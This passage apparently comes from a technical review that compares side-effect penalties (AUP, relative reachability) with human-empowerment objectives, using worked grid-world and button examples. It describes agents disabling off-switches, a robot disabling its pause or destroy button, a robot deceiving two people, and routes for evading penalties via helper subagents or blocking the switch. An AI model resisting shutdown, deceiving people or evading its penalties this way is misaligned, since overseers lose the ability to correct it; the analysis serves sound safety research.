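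Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could help its *principal*, the person it works for, within such a limit, for example by working out what that person wants. Their usual objective gives the buyer of a personal assistant no priority over strangers, and this would help with that problem. The robot would pursue the principal's goals within limits based on everybody's power.

In the main part of their paper, the robot softly maximises long-term human power, with no task reward or constraint. Their working hypothesis is that this could make the robot useful as well as safe. People would instruct it to do particular jobs. Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment methods as assistance games in which empowerment stands in for the person's unknown reward function. On that view, there is no separate task reward to combine with empowerment.

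### The eight outcomes with a task reward

The earlier example with eight outcomes shows how much the method of combination matters. Suppose the agent's task reward is 1 for Swap, 1 for Loss, 0.2 for Expansion and 0 for doing nothing. As before, all the measures use the person's options, so only the formulas differ. Empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the person can reach. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) proves this for worlds without chance by adapting an earlier result. Each score counts once, so w is the amount of task reward that offsets a lasting change of one bit.

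If the agent does nothing, the person can reach four of the eight outcomes, so the scale for AUP is 4. The unscaled penalties, summed over the eight auxiliary rewards, are 2 for Swap, 1 for Loss and 4 for Expansion.

| Agent's action | AUP | RR with weight β | Empowerment bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 2w |
| Swap | 1 − 0.5λ | 1 − 0.125β | 1 + 2w |
| Loss | 1 − 0.25λ | 1 − 0.125β | 1 + 1.58w |
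| Expansion | 0.2 − λ | 0.2 | 0.2 + 3w |

The agent takes the action with the highest score in its column.

| Method | Choice at a low weight | Choice at a high weight | Where the choice changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Loss | Nothing | λ = 4 |
| RR | Swap or Loss | Expansion | β = 6.4 |
| Empowerment bonus | Swap | Expansion | w = 0.8 |
| Empowerment must not fall below 2 bits | Swap | Swap | No weight |
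| Empowerment without a task reward | Expansion | Expansion | No weight |

For comparison, suppose an agent knows how likely the person is to want each outcome. With the earlier probabilities, the person's chance of having what they want is 80% if the agent does nothing, 65% after Swap, 60% after Loss and 100% after Expansion. If having what they want is worth v, this agent chooses Swap when v is below about 2.3 and Expansion when v is higher. The empowerment bonus leads to the same two choices in the same order. AUP leads to Loss or to doing nothing, neither of which the informed agent would ever choose.

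This result depends on Expansion being available. Without it, the informed agent chooses Swap until v passes about 6.7, then does nothing. RR also switches to doing nothing once β passes 8, and AUP still switches at 4. But an agent with the empowerment bonus chooses Swap at every weight, because the person has 2 bits of empowerment either way and only the task reward differs. The constraint permits Swap for the same reason. More generally, no weight on empowerment will stop an agent from replacing one of a person's options with another if that earns the agent its reward.

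### Choosing the weight

Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does its job effectively, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't conservative enough. This fits their results in the Options world, where the agent has to avoid pushing a crate into a corner. Side effects returned only when λ was small, so there was a range of values at which the agent finished safely.

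As λ falls, the first action to become better than doing nothing is the one with the most task reward per unit of scaled penalty. When a robot can walk round a vase, that action will usually be the detour, which earns nearly the full reward for a much smaller penalty than breaking the vase. The method is much less reassuring when the only way to earn the full reward is destructive. In the eight-outcome example, the ratio is 4 for Loss, 2 for Swap and 0.2 for Expansion. The agent does nothing until λ drops below 4 and then chooses Loss, so the first effective behaviour the designers see is harmful.

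Designers could also lower β past a good setting without recognising it. With RR and a high β, the agent chooses Expansion, which does no damage but earns only 0.2. Designers who judge the agent by its task reward may think it is still too cautious and keep lowering β. Once β falls below 6.4, the reward jumps to 1 and the person loses an option. Designers see the reward on every run, but they may not notice the lost option until somebody wants it. Competition between developers would make it harder to stop early, and unless the trials take place in a simulation, a single trial with β set too low could do permanent damage.

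In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their weights with the hidden performance function, which accounted for side effects. Nobody has such a function for an ordinary house or office, and anyone who did could use it as the reward.

A weight that works in a small world may also be far too low in a large one. The next table gives the weight above which an agent would rather do nothing than destroy one of the person's options for a task reward of 1. The second column is for the eight-outcome example, and the third is for a world with 2,000 outcomes, of which the person can reach 1,000.

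| Measure | 4 of 8 outcomes reachable | 1,000 of 2,000 outcomes reachable |
|---|---|---|
| AUP (λ) | 4 | 1,000 |
| RR (β) | 8 | 2,000 |
| Empowerment (w per bit) | 2.4 | 693 |

Under all three measures, a single option counts for less as the total grows, because RR averages over all outcomes, AUP divides by everything still attainable, and empowerment uses a logarithm. For AUP, these weights also exceed the limit on λ in worlds where finishing the task ends the episode. A λ of 4 is already too high for the agent to finish a task with a reward of 1. Turner and colleagues could use a λ of 0.67 because the harmful route in their worlds saved at most a few steps, so a small penalty outweighed that advantage.

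### Experiments on the same tasks

No published experiment appears to have tested an impact penalty and a human-empowerment objective on the same tasks. Turner and colleagues compared AUP with RR, and Krakovna and colleagues compared both with unreachability, but neither group included an agent that measured human power. In their experiments on assistants, Du, Myers, Yang and their colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference or with other versions of empowerment, and none of them included an impact penalty. Heitzig and Potham leave empirical tests to a companion paper. Arguments for preferring either family therefore rely on formulas, constructed examples and separate experiments.

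In the joint-empowerment experiment by Yang and colleagues, protecting the bystander reduced the user's reward, which gives some idea of how much reward might be lost by preserving people's options. In one layout illustrated in the paper, both people still had more empowerment and reward than with an assistant acting at random. Yang and colleagues suggest that a joint-empowerment assistant may be better aligned with society's values even though its user gets less reward. But the assistant had no task reward of its own, so the experiment doesn't show how a robot would weigh its own task against people's options.

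The weights λ and w have different units, so setting both to 0.67 would not make two agents equally cautious. For a direct comparison, experimenters would have to run each method at many weights and compare the damage at equal levels of task reward.

The choice of tasks could also determine the result in advance. Tasks with breakable objects favour penalties based on the agent's own abilities, while tasks with locks and passwords favour measures of human power, so a fair test would need both kinds. It would also need to give the empowerment agent an imperfect model of the people around it, because a perfect model would hide one of the approach's main weaknesses.

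## Helping, interfering and standing by

Side-effect penalties and human-empowerment rewards differ most clearly when an agent has no task. With the stepwise baseline, idling incurs no penalty. RR and AUP penalties are never negative, so no action can score higher than idling unless it earns a task reward larger than its penalty. By contrast, a robot rewarded for human power has a reason to help people who haven't asked for help.

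### Opening a locked door

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham tested whether such a robot would learn to help. In a small grid world, a person wants to reach a square beyond a locked door that they can't open. The robot can open it with a key from elsewhere in the grid. It doesn't know which square the person wants, and it gets no reward when they reach it. Heitzig and Potham made every open cell a possible goal. The robot first learned how a person would move towards each goal, and then learned its own behaviour with human power as its only reward. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

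The robot must also move out of the doorway to help the person. Suppose the grid has 20 open cells, five of them on the person's side of the door. If we ignore discounting and mistakes, the person has log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of power while the door is locked, and log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, once they can walk through. If the robot unlocks the door and then stands in the doorway, the person still has 2.3 bits.

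The experiment shows that the measure can produce a useful sequence of actions without any guess about the person's goal. But it was an easy test, with one map and one simulated person. Heitzig and Potham chose learning settings that had converged reliably in preliminary runs, and nobody in the grid had a reason to keep the door locked.

The experiments in this grid didn't include a penalised robot, so its behaviour here is deduced from the formulas. Suppose the robot has no task reward and the person stands still. With undiscounted RR, if the robot can put the key back and lock the door again, every state stays within its reach. Opening the door and idling then both have a penalty of 0, so the robot has no reason to prefer either. With discounting, any move takes the robot one step away from the state it was in, so idling is strictly better. AUP also favours idling, because almost any step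 changes at least one auxiliary value. If the robot can't lock the door again, RR penalises opening it even without discounting, and AUP adds a large penalty if an auxiliary reward depends on the door being locked.

A task reward changes this. If somebody tells the robot to open the door and it earns 1 for obeying, a small penalty won't stop it. A penalised robot can therefore follow instructions well, but it never helps without being told to.

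Helping without being asked has disadvantages too. In a real house, people usually lock doors for a reason. Unless it predicted harm, a robot that maximises human power would unlock the medicine cupboard as well, because everything inside adds to what people can do.

Help can also make people dependent. If the person could use the key themselves, a robot that opens the door every time would give them the same 4.3 bits as one that hands over the key, but only until it breaks down. Heitzig and Potham suggest including a small chance of breakdown at each step in the robot's model of the world, which makes handing over the key score higher.

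A robot could avoid some unwanted help by letting people choose how it helps. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot with a few buttons, which can label each button with one way of behaving. If there are more possible goals than buttons, the robot can sort the goals into groups. It starts with one random goal per button, works out the behaviour that best serves each group, moves every goal to the button that serves it best, and repeats until little changes. The proposal assumes that the person is fully rational, and Heitzig and Potham haven't tested it.

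### Choices that use up options

People often choose things that leave them with fewer options, such as eating their food, signing contracts and making promises. A robot penalised relative to the stepwise baseline stands by in all these cases, but using the starting state as the baseline can make it interfere.

Krakovna and colleagues object that maximising empowerment encourages interference. They are right about the agent's own empowerment, since the agent loses options when somebody eats the sushi and so has a reason to stop them.

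By contrast, a robot that preserves the person's empowerment and looks one step ahead leaves the dish where it is. With the dish in front of them, the person can eat it or leave it, which is 1 bit of empowerment. If the robot takes the dish away, they have 0 bits.

A longer horizon creates a subtler problem, because it can reward the robot for delaying help. Suppose the robot calculates empowerment over ten steps and receives a reward for each bit at every step. A hungry person has 1 bit while they can reach the dish within ten steps, and 0 bits once they have eaten. The robot receives the reward for one step if it serves the dish at once, but for ten steps if it serves the dish nine steps late.

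The robot could even postpone the meal for ever if its calculation assumes that it will stand still from now on, because the person would always appear to be about to eat. If the calculation includes what the robot will actually do, a robot that never serves the dish scores 0. So the objection fails for taking food away, but the robot still has a reason to delay a choice that disappears once the person makes it.

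In some cases, a longer planning horizon reduces interference. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested an assistant that tried to keep as many states as possible within another agent's reach. That agent could earn a high reward at the end of a tunnel. With a short planning horizon, the assistant blocked the agent's path because an agent in a tunnel has few options, but with a longer horizon it got out of the way.

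A binding contract can work in the same way. Suppose a person can choose among four jobs every year, which is 2 bits of empowerment. An apprenticeship would leave them no choice for three years and then qualify them for 16 jobs, or 4 bits. If the robot discounts each year by a factor of 0.9, the discounted total is 20 bits without the apprenticeship and 29.2 with it, so the robot favours it. With a factor of 0.7, the totals are 6.7 and 4.6, so the robot has a reason to stop the person from applying.

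But some promises never open up enough new options to make up for the ones they remove. If the person takes a lifelong vow that leaves them with 0 bits, the robot compares 20 without the vow to 0 with it at a discount factor of 0.9, and 200 to 0 at 0.99. The further ahead the robot looks, the more it gains by preventing the vow. The formula doesn't account for the person's reasons for taking the vow, which may be excellent.

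The two measures of human power treat an addictive drug differently. Suppose a person has six options and chooses among them with a rationality β of 3. By the menu formula, their goal-based power is 1.94 bits. Offering them the drug as a seventh option raises this to 2.05 bits, so a short-sighted robot offers it. If addiction later lowers β to 1, their power over the original six options falls to −0.43 bits, so a far-sighted robot may withhold the drug. Channel capacity for the six options is 2.58 bits before and after addiction, because all six actions still work. A robot that maximises capacity would register the addiction only if the addiction also took away some of those actions.

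### Means of self-harm

Heitzig and Potham analyse a starker case, in which a robot can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill increases the person's power because it gives them another option, but taking it removes nearly all their other options.

Suppose the person can attain x goals with certainty while awake and only one, staying alive, in a coma. At each step, there is a probability p that they take the pill if they have it. In the simplest version of the model, where they would be almost certain to succeed if they wanted the coma, the robot provides the pill only if

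p < (1 − γ_r) / (γ_r · (x² − 1))

where γ_r is the robot's discount factor. The table gives the highest p at which the robot would still hand over the pill.

| Goals the person can attain | γ_r = 0.5 | γ_r = 0.9 | γ_r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 3.7% | 0.34% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |

A robot with γ_r = 0 always provides the pill, because it counts only the person's present power. A far-sighted robot is much stricter, and strictest with people who have the most to lose. With 100 attainable goals and γ_r = 0.99, it refuses unless the risk is below about one in a million per step. This strictness seems reasonable for a pill with no other use.

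If a car raised the same person's attainable goals from 100 to 150, the same calculation would allow a risk of about 3.4 in 100,000 per step of losing everything. That is about 1.2% a year if a step is a day, or about 26% if it is an hour. The amount of paternalism thus depends on the length of a time step, unless the designer adjusts γ_r to match.

Oddly, the model also makes the robot most willing to provide a drastic option when it expects the person not to use it. The robot accounts for how likely people are to take the pill but not why, so it treats a considered decision the same as a mistake.

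RR with the stepwise baseline, by contrast, penalises the robot for contributing to harm but not for allowing it. If the robot hands over the pill and its model predicts that the person will take it, the robot is penalised because it can no longer reach states in which the person is awake. If the pill is already on the bedside table, the robot can watch the person take it without any penalty. This protects people's freedom to make their own choices, but it also leaves them without help in an emergency.

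### Whether long-term empowerment is enough

Some advocates of human empowerment believe that a long enough horizon removes most of these conflicts. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more knowledge, money, health and influence. They infer that an AI that increases a person's long-term empowerment will serve that person's long-term goals, whatever those are. On this view, the AI needs to learn people's values mainly to help with short-term pleasures, such as spending money on a good meal.

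When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight in their Lunar Lander experiments, the assistant overrode the player and hovered, apparently because a craft near the ground has fewer places to go. Critics conclude that empowerment isn't safe to maximise. Advocates reply that the game is too short to be a fair test. If fuel were limited and the crew had years of work ahead of them, landing safely would preserve more options than hovering until the craft crashed.

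The reply works for landing and for the apprenticeship because both lead to more options later. It doesn't work for the lifelong vow or for giving one's savings to a stranger. Critics also point out that nobody knows how long the horizon should be. If it is too short, the AI watches people too closely, and if it is too long, the AI never lets them spend anything. Advocates suggest matching the AI's discount rate to the person's, but this requires the AI to learn something about what the person wants.

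Advocates describe some apparent losses as exchanges. A tourist who pays for a trip in a deep-sea submarine ends up with less money but gains knowledge and a story that may impress people. This description is plausible for the tourist, but much less so for a protester who volunteers to be tied to a tree.

The two sides disagree most sharply about people who want to die. An AI that maximised only a person's empowerment would always oppose their dying. Advocates see this as a strength, because people who want to die are usually suffering, and they think most would rather end the suffering than their lives. Critics answer that euthanasia is legal in several countries and is sometimes the right choice. The advocates' argument is a good reason to treat pain and depression first, but it doesn't settle what should happen when treatment has failed. The AI would oppose the person's death even then.

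Critics also worry about manipulation. An AI could make a person more powerful later by giving them resources, or by making them want power more and less inclined to use it up. Advocates reply that a very capable AI would find it easier to produce the resources itself, and that it would have to preserve the person's identity for their empowerment to mean anything. The first reply is a guess about which method is easier, and an AI could use both. The second depends on how the designer defines identity, since a strong optimiser would look for the largest useful change that the definition allows.

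Channel capacity and goal-based power don't depend on what a person actually wants, so a robot can't raise the current value of either by changing what the person wants. But a robot that predicts a particular person's behaviour can still gain by making them less likely to use up their options. Heitzig and Potham's robot can also gain by changing people's habits and beliefs, which are part of its model of them.

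In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the robot gains by deceiving two people about each other. Each person has one goal and can either cooperate or defect.

| What they do | First person's chance of success | Second person's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Only the first cooperates | 1/3 | 1 |
| Only the second cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
| Both defect | 1/6 | 1/6 |

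If each person correctly predicts what the other will do, one cooperates and the other defects. If the robot convinces each that the other will defect, both cooperate, because cooperating with a defector gives a 1/3 chance of success and defecting gives only 1/6. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this lie raises their combined power P from −3.3 to −1.8 bits, so the robot prefers it, even though one person loses a guaranteed success.

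Heitzig and Potham suggest discouraging such lies by penalising the gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts. They also expect the robot to follow social norms that help people reach their goals, such as driving on the agreed side of the road. This expectation may not hold for a norm against meddling in other adults' private decisions, because the robot can sometimes raise measured power by breaking it.

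### Asking for confirmation

Asking "are you sure?" is a milder way to intervene than refusing. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham work out how often a robot should ask. A person wants the robot to do either A or B, and makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, both when giving the command and at each confirmation. The robot commits in advance to a number of confirmations. If the answers don't all agree, the process starts again. The person's discount factor is 0.99, and the robot considers only the person's present power.

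If k is the total number of times the person has to state the choice, including the original command, and ε is the error rate, the person's capability for either goal is

C = γ^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ^k (1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k))

The numerator is the discounted chance of getting the right result in the first round. The denominator adds the chance of succeeding in later rounds.

| Confirmations | Chance that the robot does what the person wanted | Average number of steps | Capability |
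|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 | 0.891 |
| 1 | 98.8% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 4.1 | 0.958 |
| 3 | 99.98% | 6.1 | 0.941 |

The best value is k = 2, which means one confirmation. A second confirmation would prevent a few more mistakes, but the added delay would outweigh that benefit.

If the person makes errors 1% of the time, the robot should obey at once. At 30%, it should ask for confirmation twice, but at 48% it should ask only once, because the person so often fails to confirm a command that they meant.

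In the model, every answer is a fresh attempt. But people get used to confirmation prompts and click "yes" without reading them. When they do, the second answer repeats the first mistake and asking achieves little. The model also treats all commands alike, although most people would want a robot to check more carefully before deleting a photo album than before switching on a lamp.

A robot that also values people's future power has another reason to ask questions. Once it carries out an irreversible command, the person can no longer change their mind, so each further question keeps the choice open a little longer. The same incentive delayed the sushi. In the model, the robot can't keep asking indefinitely because it has committed to a fixed number of questions.

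According to Heitzig and Potham, a robot that maximises channel capacity has no reason to ask whether a person meant a command, because its measure does not account for mistakes. A penalised agent that earns its task reward by carrying out commands as given has no reason to ask either. RR and AUP penalise an irreversible action equally whether the person meant the command or misspoke, and asking only delays the reward. The penalty might still make the agent refuse a destructive command, but the agent would then refuse even when the person meant it.

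## Shutdown, correction and the agent's own power

When an agent won't ask whether a command was a mistake, people may still be able to switch it off, if it lets them. The measures differ sharply in how they treat an agent that escapes shutdown. Such an agent usually destroys nothing and can do more than if it were off, so a penalty on losses barely increases when it escapes.

Turner and colleagues penalise gains in an agent's power because these can prevent correction. They describe a factory agent that predicts its own shutdown and hides, so its designers can no longer correct its reward.

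Turner and colleagues want an agent to accept shutdown without having a reason to shut itself down. A penalty on all differences in attainable utility achieves both if the agent compares each action with idling. If people are about to switch the agent off, idling leads to shutdown and incurs no penalty. If nobody is about to switch it off, shutting itself down reduces its attainable utility to zero, which incurs a large penalty. But reporting its own mistake incurs the same large penalty if people respond by switching the agent off.

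### The Correction world

Turner and colleagues tested this in an off-switch world they call Correction. The episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables the off-switch. The agent can't reach its goal without doing so, so the best outcome is for it to leave the task unfinished.

| Agent | Correction |
|---|---|
| AUP (stepwise baseline, all differences) | Passed |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Passed |
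| AUP, losses only | Failed |
| RR (inaction baseline, losses only) | Failed |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Failed |
| AUP, model-free | Failed |
| Q-learning without a penalty | Failed |

RR and the losses-only version of AUP failed because staying on doesn't lower any auxiliary value. The model-free version failed because it compares disabling the switch now with idling for one step, after which the agent can still disable it. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which the agent is running. With γ at 0.996, running for ever is worth 250. Idling for one step first is worth 249, so the penalty for disabling the switch now is only 1. Full AUP uses rollouts to compare the two futures after several steps of inaction. By then the agent is off in one and running in the other, so nearly all of the 250 counts towards the penalty.

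Krakovna and colleagues ran their agents in this world, but only with the starting-state and inaction baselines. With the inaction baseline, RR and attainable utility agents disabled the switch if the penalty counted only losses and left it alone if it counted all differences. Agents with the unreachability penalty also left the switch alone.

Suppose there are 100 states, one of which is "switched off". In the baseline, the agent is off and can reach only that state. If it disables the switch, it can reach 60 other states but can never be switched off. The relative reachability penalty is 1/100, or 0.01, if only lost states count, and 61/100, or 0.61, if gained states count too. The unreachability penalty is 1, because the agent can't get back to the baseline.

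In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, agents with the starting-state baseline left the switch alone under every measure, probably because disabling it is irreversible. This seems to contradict Turner and colleagues, whose starting-state agent disabled the switch. The penalty weights may explain the difference. Turner and colleagues used a weight (λ) of 0.67 and found that the starting-state agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, while Krakovna and colleagues tuned the weight for each penalty.

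They add that their result doesn't carry over to another grid world, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. So the result depends on how the designer represents shutdown.

In the Correction world, shutdown is also certain and only two steps away, whereas people rarely use most real off-switches. Suppose somebody has a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching the agent off at each step, and the agent needs 100 steps to earn a reward of 1. Disabling the switch then raises the agent's expected discounted reward by about 0.064. The chance of shutdown during a nine-step rollout is only 0.9%, so at a λ of 0.67 the scaled penalty for avoiding shutdown is about 0.006. Unless damaging the switch itself incurs a substantial penalty, the agent does better by disabling it. A 100-step rollout would make the penalty for avoiding shutdown about ten times as large, roughly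 enough to cancel the gain.

Penalising gains in ability can also obstruct desirable change, as Krakovna and colleagues warned. An agent that has to invent a better solar cell, for example, must first learn materials science, which makes it better at many other things. Defenders of AUP reply that the agent weighs the penalty against its reward, so it can still learn what it needs and will prefer plans that don't add unnecessary abilities. That is true if the penalty has a suitable weight, but some useful jobs require a large gain in ability. For those, the designer has to accept either a weak penalty or an agent that does nothing.

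### Pause and destroy buttons

Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that maximises human power and has two buttons. One pauses the robot, and a person can restart it by pressing the button again. The other destroys the robot. The robot can enable or disable both buttons while it is running.

The person has y bits of power with the robot's help and x bits without it, so the help is worth d = y − x bits. Each enabled button adds 1 bit, because it gives the person a choice between two further outcomes. The robot expects the person to have it paused at any given step with probability p, and to destroy it with probability q whenever they can.

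The pause button provides its bit all the time but costs the person d bits whenever the robot is paused. If x and y are large, the robot does better by enabling the button when

γ · p · d < 1

where γ is the robot's discount factor. The destroy button also adds a bit, but once the person presses it, they lose the robot's help and the use of both buttons for ever. If the pause button is worth enabling, the destroy button is too when

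γ · q · (1 + d(1 − γp)) < 1 − γ

The right-hand side is close to 0 for a far-sighted robot, so even a small chance of destruction is too much. A robot with γ = 0 would leave both buttons enabled, because it counts only the bits they add now.

In a numerical example, the person has 100 bits with the robot and 90 without it, and γ is 0.99. If q isn't negligible and p is below about 1/11, the robot enables the pause button but not the destroy button. Heitzig and Potham conclude that for most combinations of parameters, the robot will disable its destroy button and leave its pause button working. It disables the pause button too if p, q or d is too large.

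The exact limits depend on a detail of the proof. It measures how disempowered the person is by y^(−ξη), whereas the objective stated in the main part of the paper gives 2^(−ξηy) for one person. With the stated objective and ξ = η = 1, the condition for the pause button becomes

γ · p · (2^d − 1) < 1

which is much stricter when the robot is very helpful. The table gives the limits for γ = 0.99.

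| Value of the robot's help | Highest p for a working pause button (proof) | Highest p for a working pause button (stated objective) | Highest q for a working destroy button (proof, p = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | No limit | No limit | 0.52% |
| 2 bits | 51% | 34% | 0.35% |
| 5 bits | 20% | 3.3% | 0.18% |
| 10 bits | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10% |

### What human power leaves out

Heitzig and Potham describe their robot as corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it. They base this partly on the fact that it asks for confirmation and hesitates before irreversible actions. But they acknowledge that it may refuse to be destroyed or even paused. Since it refuses only when refusing raises human power by their measure, they say it isn't clear that the refusal is undesirable. This argument assumes that the measure and the robot's estimates are right, but people want an off-switch mainly for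 cases where something is wrong.

The robot estimates both p and d itself and takes no account of why somebody might press a button, so it can become less likely to let people stop it as their reasons for stopping it grow. Suppose it believes that its help is worth 5 bits when it is actually doing harm. Its owners notice and start pausing it a quarter of the time. By the proof's formula, the robot tolerates being paused at most 20% of the time, so it disables the button.

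The measure also gives the buttons no special status. A working destroy button adds 1 bit, the same as a lamp switch that doubles the number of attainable goals. Yet being able to remove a robot protects a person's other options if the robot later changes for the worse. People may also care about having the final say, whatever else they can do. Many would rather have 90 bits and depend on nobody than have 100 bits and depend on a robot they can't remove, even though the measure scores the second position higher.

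Heitzig and Potham suggest a partial remedy in which the designer adds to the robot's world model a small chance, at each step, that the robot becomes permanently corrupted and starts to *minimise* human power. The robot would then have a reason to leave people a way of stopping it. But in the button example, a corrupted robot could disable the destroy button straight away, so the remedy would help only if the robot had first given up its ability to do that. Their objective does favour binding commitments, but they don't work out the button example with this change.

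Nayebi uses several objectives rather than one measure to produce this behaviour. Three of them, deferring to people, keeping the off-switch accessible and telling the truth, rank above the AUP-style penalty, so no amount of task reward can justify blocking the switch. The designer has to identify the switch in advance, which a general measure of options was supposed to make unnecessary, but listing one switch is much easier than listing every object the agent shouldn't damage.

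### Penalising the agent's own gains

An agent can leave its off-switch alone and still accumulate money, passwords and copies of itself. In the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner asks whether people can build capable agents that have limited impact and don't seek power, even without fully solving the problem of aligning them with human interests.

Turner's case for using AUP against such gains rests on his *catastrophic convergence conjecture*. Under this conjecture, when the best policy for a misaligned goal leads to catastrophe, the cause tends to be the agent's incentive to seek power. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and more time switched on. If people hold those resources, the agent gains by taking them, whether its goal is to make paperclips or paint cars. A large enough penalty on gaining power would remove that incentive,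 even if the agent's goal were still wrong.

Relative reachability (RR) doesn't limit an agent's power when it counts only losses, because an agent that obtains the password to every computer in a company loses no access itself. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) does penalise that gain.

The conjecture doesn't cover all serious harm. For example, an assistant rewarded for keeping a patient healthy could kill the patient without gaining any power, if its reward is highest when the patient can no longer fall ill. Turner accepts that such cases are possible but distinguishes them from catastrophes that destroy people's prospects in general.

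The conjecture rests on an informal argument. Researchers have proved theorems about when power-seeking is optimal, but Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* disputes how much they establish. Thorstad also mentions other objections to the wider argument, such as denying that anyone able to build such systems will have strong incentives to do so. If misaligned agents can cause catastrophes without seeking power, a penalty on power protects against only part of the danger.

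In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising the agent's empowerment, with a similar aim. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the agent's actions. A robot arm with 16 commands that move it to 16 places has 4 bits of empowerment. Dividing the same range of movement into 256 places raises this to 8 bits, although the arm can do no more damage.

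The number of bits of empowerment also doesn't reflect what is at stake, as Amodei and colleagues recognised. An agent that can only choose whether to cut off a city's electricity has 1 bit, while one that can write any of a thousand words in a private notebook has about 10. Without a baseline, an agent penalised for its empowerment also has a reason to switch itself off, because doing so reduces its empowerment to zero. AUP avoids that incentive by comparing each action with idling.

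A human-empowerment objective has no term for the robot's own power, so it doesn't limit that power. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that does research and tells a person everything it finds. If the robot can understand some findings that the person can't, it gains more power than the person does. Suppose the person's power rises from 3 bits to 4 and the robot's from 5 to 12. Only the person's gain counts towards the objective. AUP would penalise the robot's gain and might prevent the research altogether.

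Heitzig and Potham call this *inadvertent* power-seeking and say it is debatable whether it is a problem when human power is also rising. This power-seeking matters less if the robot's objective and model are reliable. If they aren't, people will have more power by the robot's estimate but less chance of stopping it.

### A helper that holds the power

AUP limits what the agent itself can achieve, so the agent can get round the penalty by building a helper, called a *subagent*, and letting it hold the power. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong developed this objection in a series of posts. In *Appendix*, he argues that a powerful helper has many ways to keep the measured penalty very low by holding the agent's expected auxiliary rewards steady.

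Suppose a robot has one auxiliary reward of 10 for opening a safe six steps away. With γ at 0.9, its attainable utility is 10 × 0.9⁶, or 5.31. The robot's route to its task passes within one step of the safe, where its attainable utility would be 9, so with the inaction baseline it would incur a penalty of 3.69.

The robot instead builds a helper and sends it along that route while staying where it is. If the helper won't open the safe for the robot, the robot's attainable utility remains 5.31 and the penalty is zero, even when the helper is standing beside the safe. This works only if the robot gives up some control. If the helper would open the safe on the robot's command, the robot's attainable utility would rise just as if it had gone there itself.

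With the stepwise baseline, the evasion can be even simpler. The robot programs the helper to do nothing for two steps and then pursue the robot's goal. During construction, the robot can still pursue its auxiliary reward as well as before, so building the helper incurs no penalty. Afterwards, the robot idles for ever, which this baseline never penalises, and nothing restricts the helper.

Inaction rollouts make this harder. The robot compares futures in which it stands idle, and it also plans to stand idle in reality, so the helper can't behave well in the imagined future and differently in the real one. The helper therefore has to keep the robot's auxiliary values where they would have been without the helper, though it may still be able to gain power of its own.

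Whether a helper can defeat a penalty with the inaction baseline depends on what the penalty counts:

| What the penalty counts | Behaviour the agent needs | Effect of a helper |
|---|---|---|
| Losses only, as in RR | Keep its abilities | The penalty still works |
| Gains only | Avoid new abilities | The helper largely defeats the penalty |
| All differences, as in AUP | Keep its abilities constant | The helper can gain power, but the agent can't give up its own |

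If the robot gives the helper its only pair of legs, for example, the robot loses abilities and is penalised, unless the helper still obeys it. The penalty on losses therefore still applies. But a helper can evade the penalty on gains, which is what lets AUP pass the off-switch test. RR resists the helper better but fails the off-switch test.

An obvious reply is to include the helper's abilities in the calculation, but a helper is hard to define. A boulder that the robot sets rolling towards a lever also carries out the robot's plan. Asking what it could do if it wanted something else makes as little sense for the boulder as for a machine with a fixed program.

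Turner's reply is the version of AUP whose only auxiliary reward is the agent's own task reward, R. Its penalty is

λ · |Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, no-op)| / Q_R(s, no-op)

and a later version counts only gains. A helper that works on the task raises Q_R, so the agent can't hide its contribution. With γ at 0.996, taking the next useful step instead of idling raises Q_R by about 0.4%. Building a helper that doubles the expected reward raises it by 100%, so the penalty is about 250 times as large.

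This answers the basic objection, but critics doubt that any weight would work well, because the agent might do nothing if the weight is high and only maximise its reward if it is low. They say this version was tested only in the off-switch world.

Defenders also argue that an agent with many auxiliary rewards would have to satisfy many constraints at once, so building a suitable helper might be impractical. That is plausible for grid-world agents, which have no parts to build a helper from. But a highly capable agent would have many more ways to meet the constraints. It would also only need a smaller penalty than it would incur by doing the job itself, not a penalty of zero.

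The objection applies even without a helper. A penalty based on what an agent *could* do falls whenever the agent restricts its own future choices, even if it can still carry out the harmful plan. For example, the agent could build a machine that stops it whenever it starts to pursue an auxiliary reward. It could then become much better at its task without changing the measured values.

### Whether human power avoids the loophole

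A measure of human power avoids the basic version of this trick, because it doesn't depend on who holds the power that people have lost. If a helper locks a resident out of their house, the resident loses the same bit of power as if the robot had locked the door. The robot has to predict what the helper will do, but it doesn't have to decide whether the helper counts as part of itself.

A similar loophole remains, however, if the robot also has a task reward. Human power is a total over all the goals a person might have, but the person pursues only a few of them. Suppose a person can attain any of 100 goals with certainty, and one of them is to stop the robot. The robot builds a helper that assists with the other 99 but blocks anyone who heads for the off-switch. The person's power falls by log₂(100/99), or about 0.014 bits. The robot can offset that loss by making two more goals attainable.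 It doesn't need to guess anyone's goals in advance, because the helper can wait until somebody approaches the switch.

In Heitzig and Potham's button example, blocking the switch would lower the person's measured power by a whole bit, because every other goal comes in two versions, one with the robot running and one with it stopped. How well the off-switch is protected therefore depends on how the designer lists the goals. A robot with no task reward has less reason to exploit this, but the example shows that it may still block the switch if it believes people are better off with it running.
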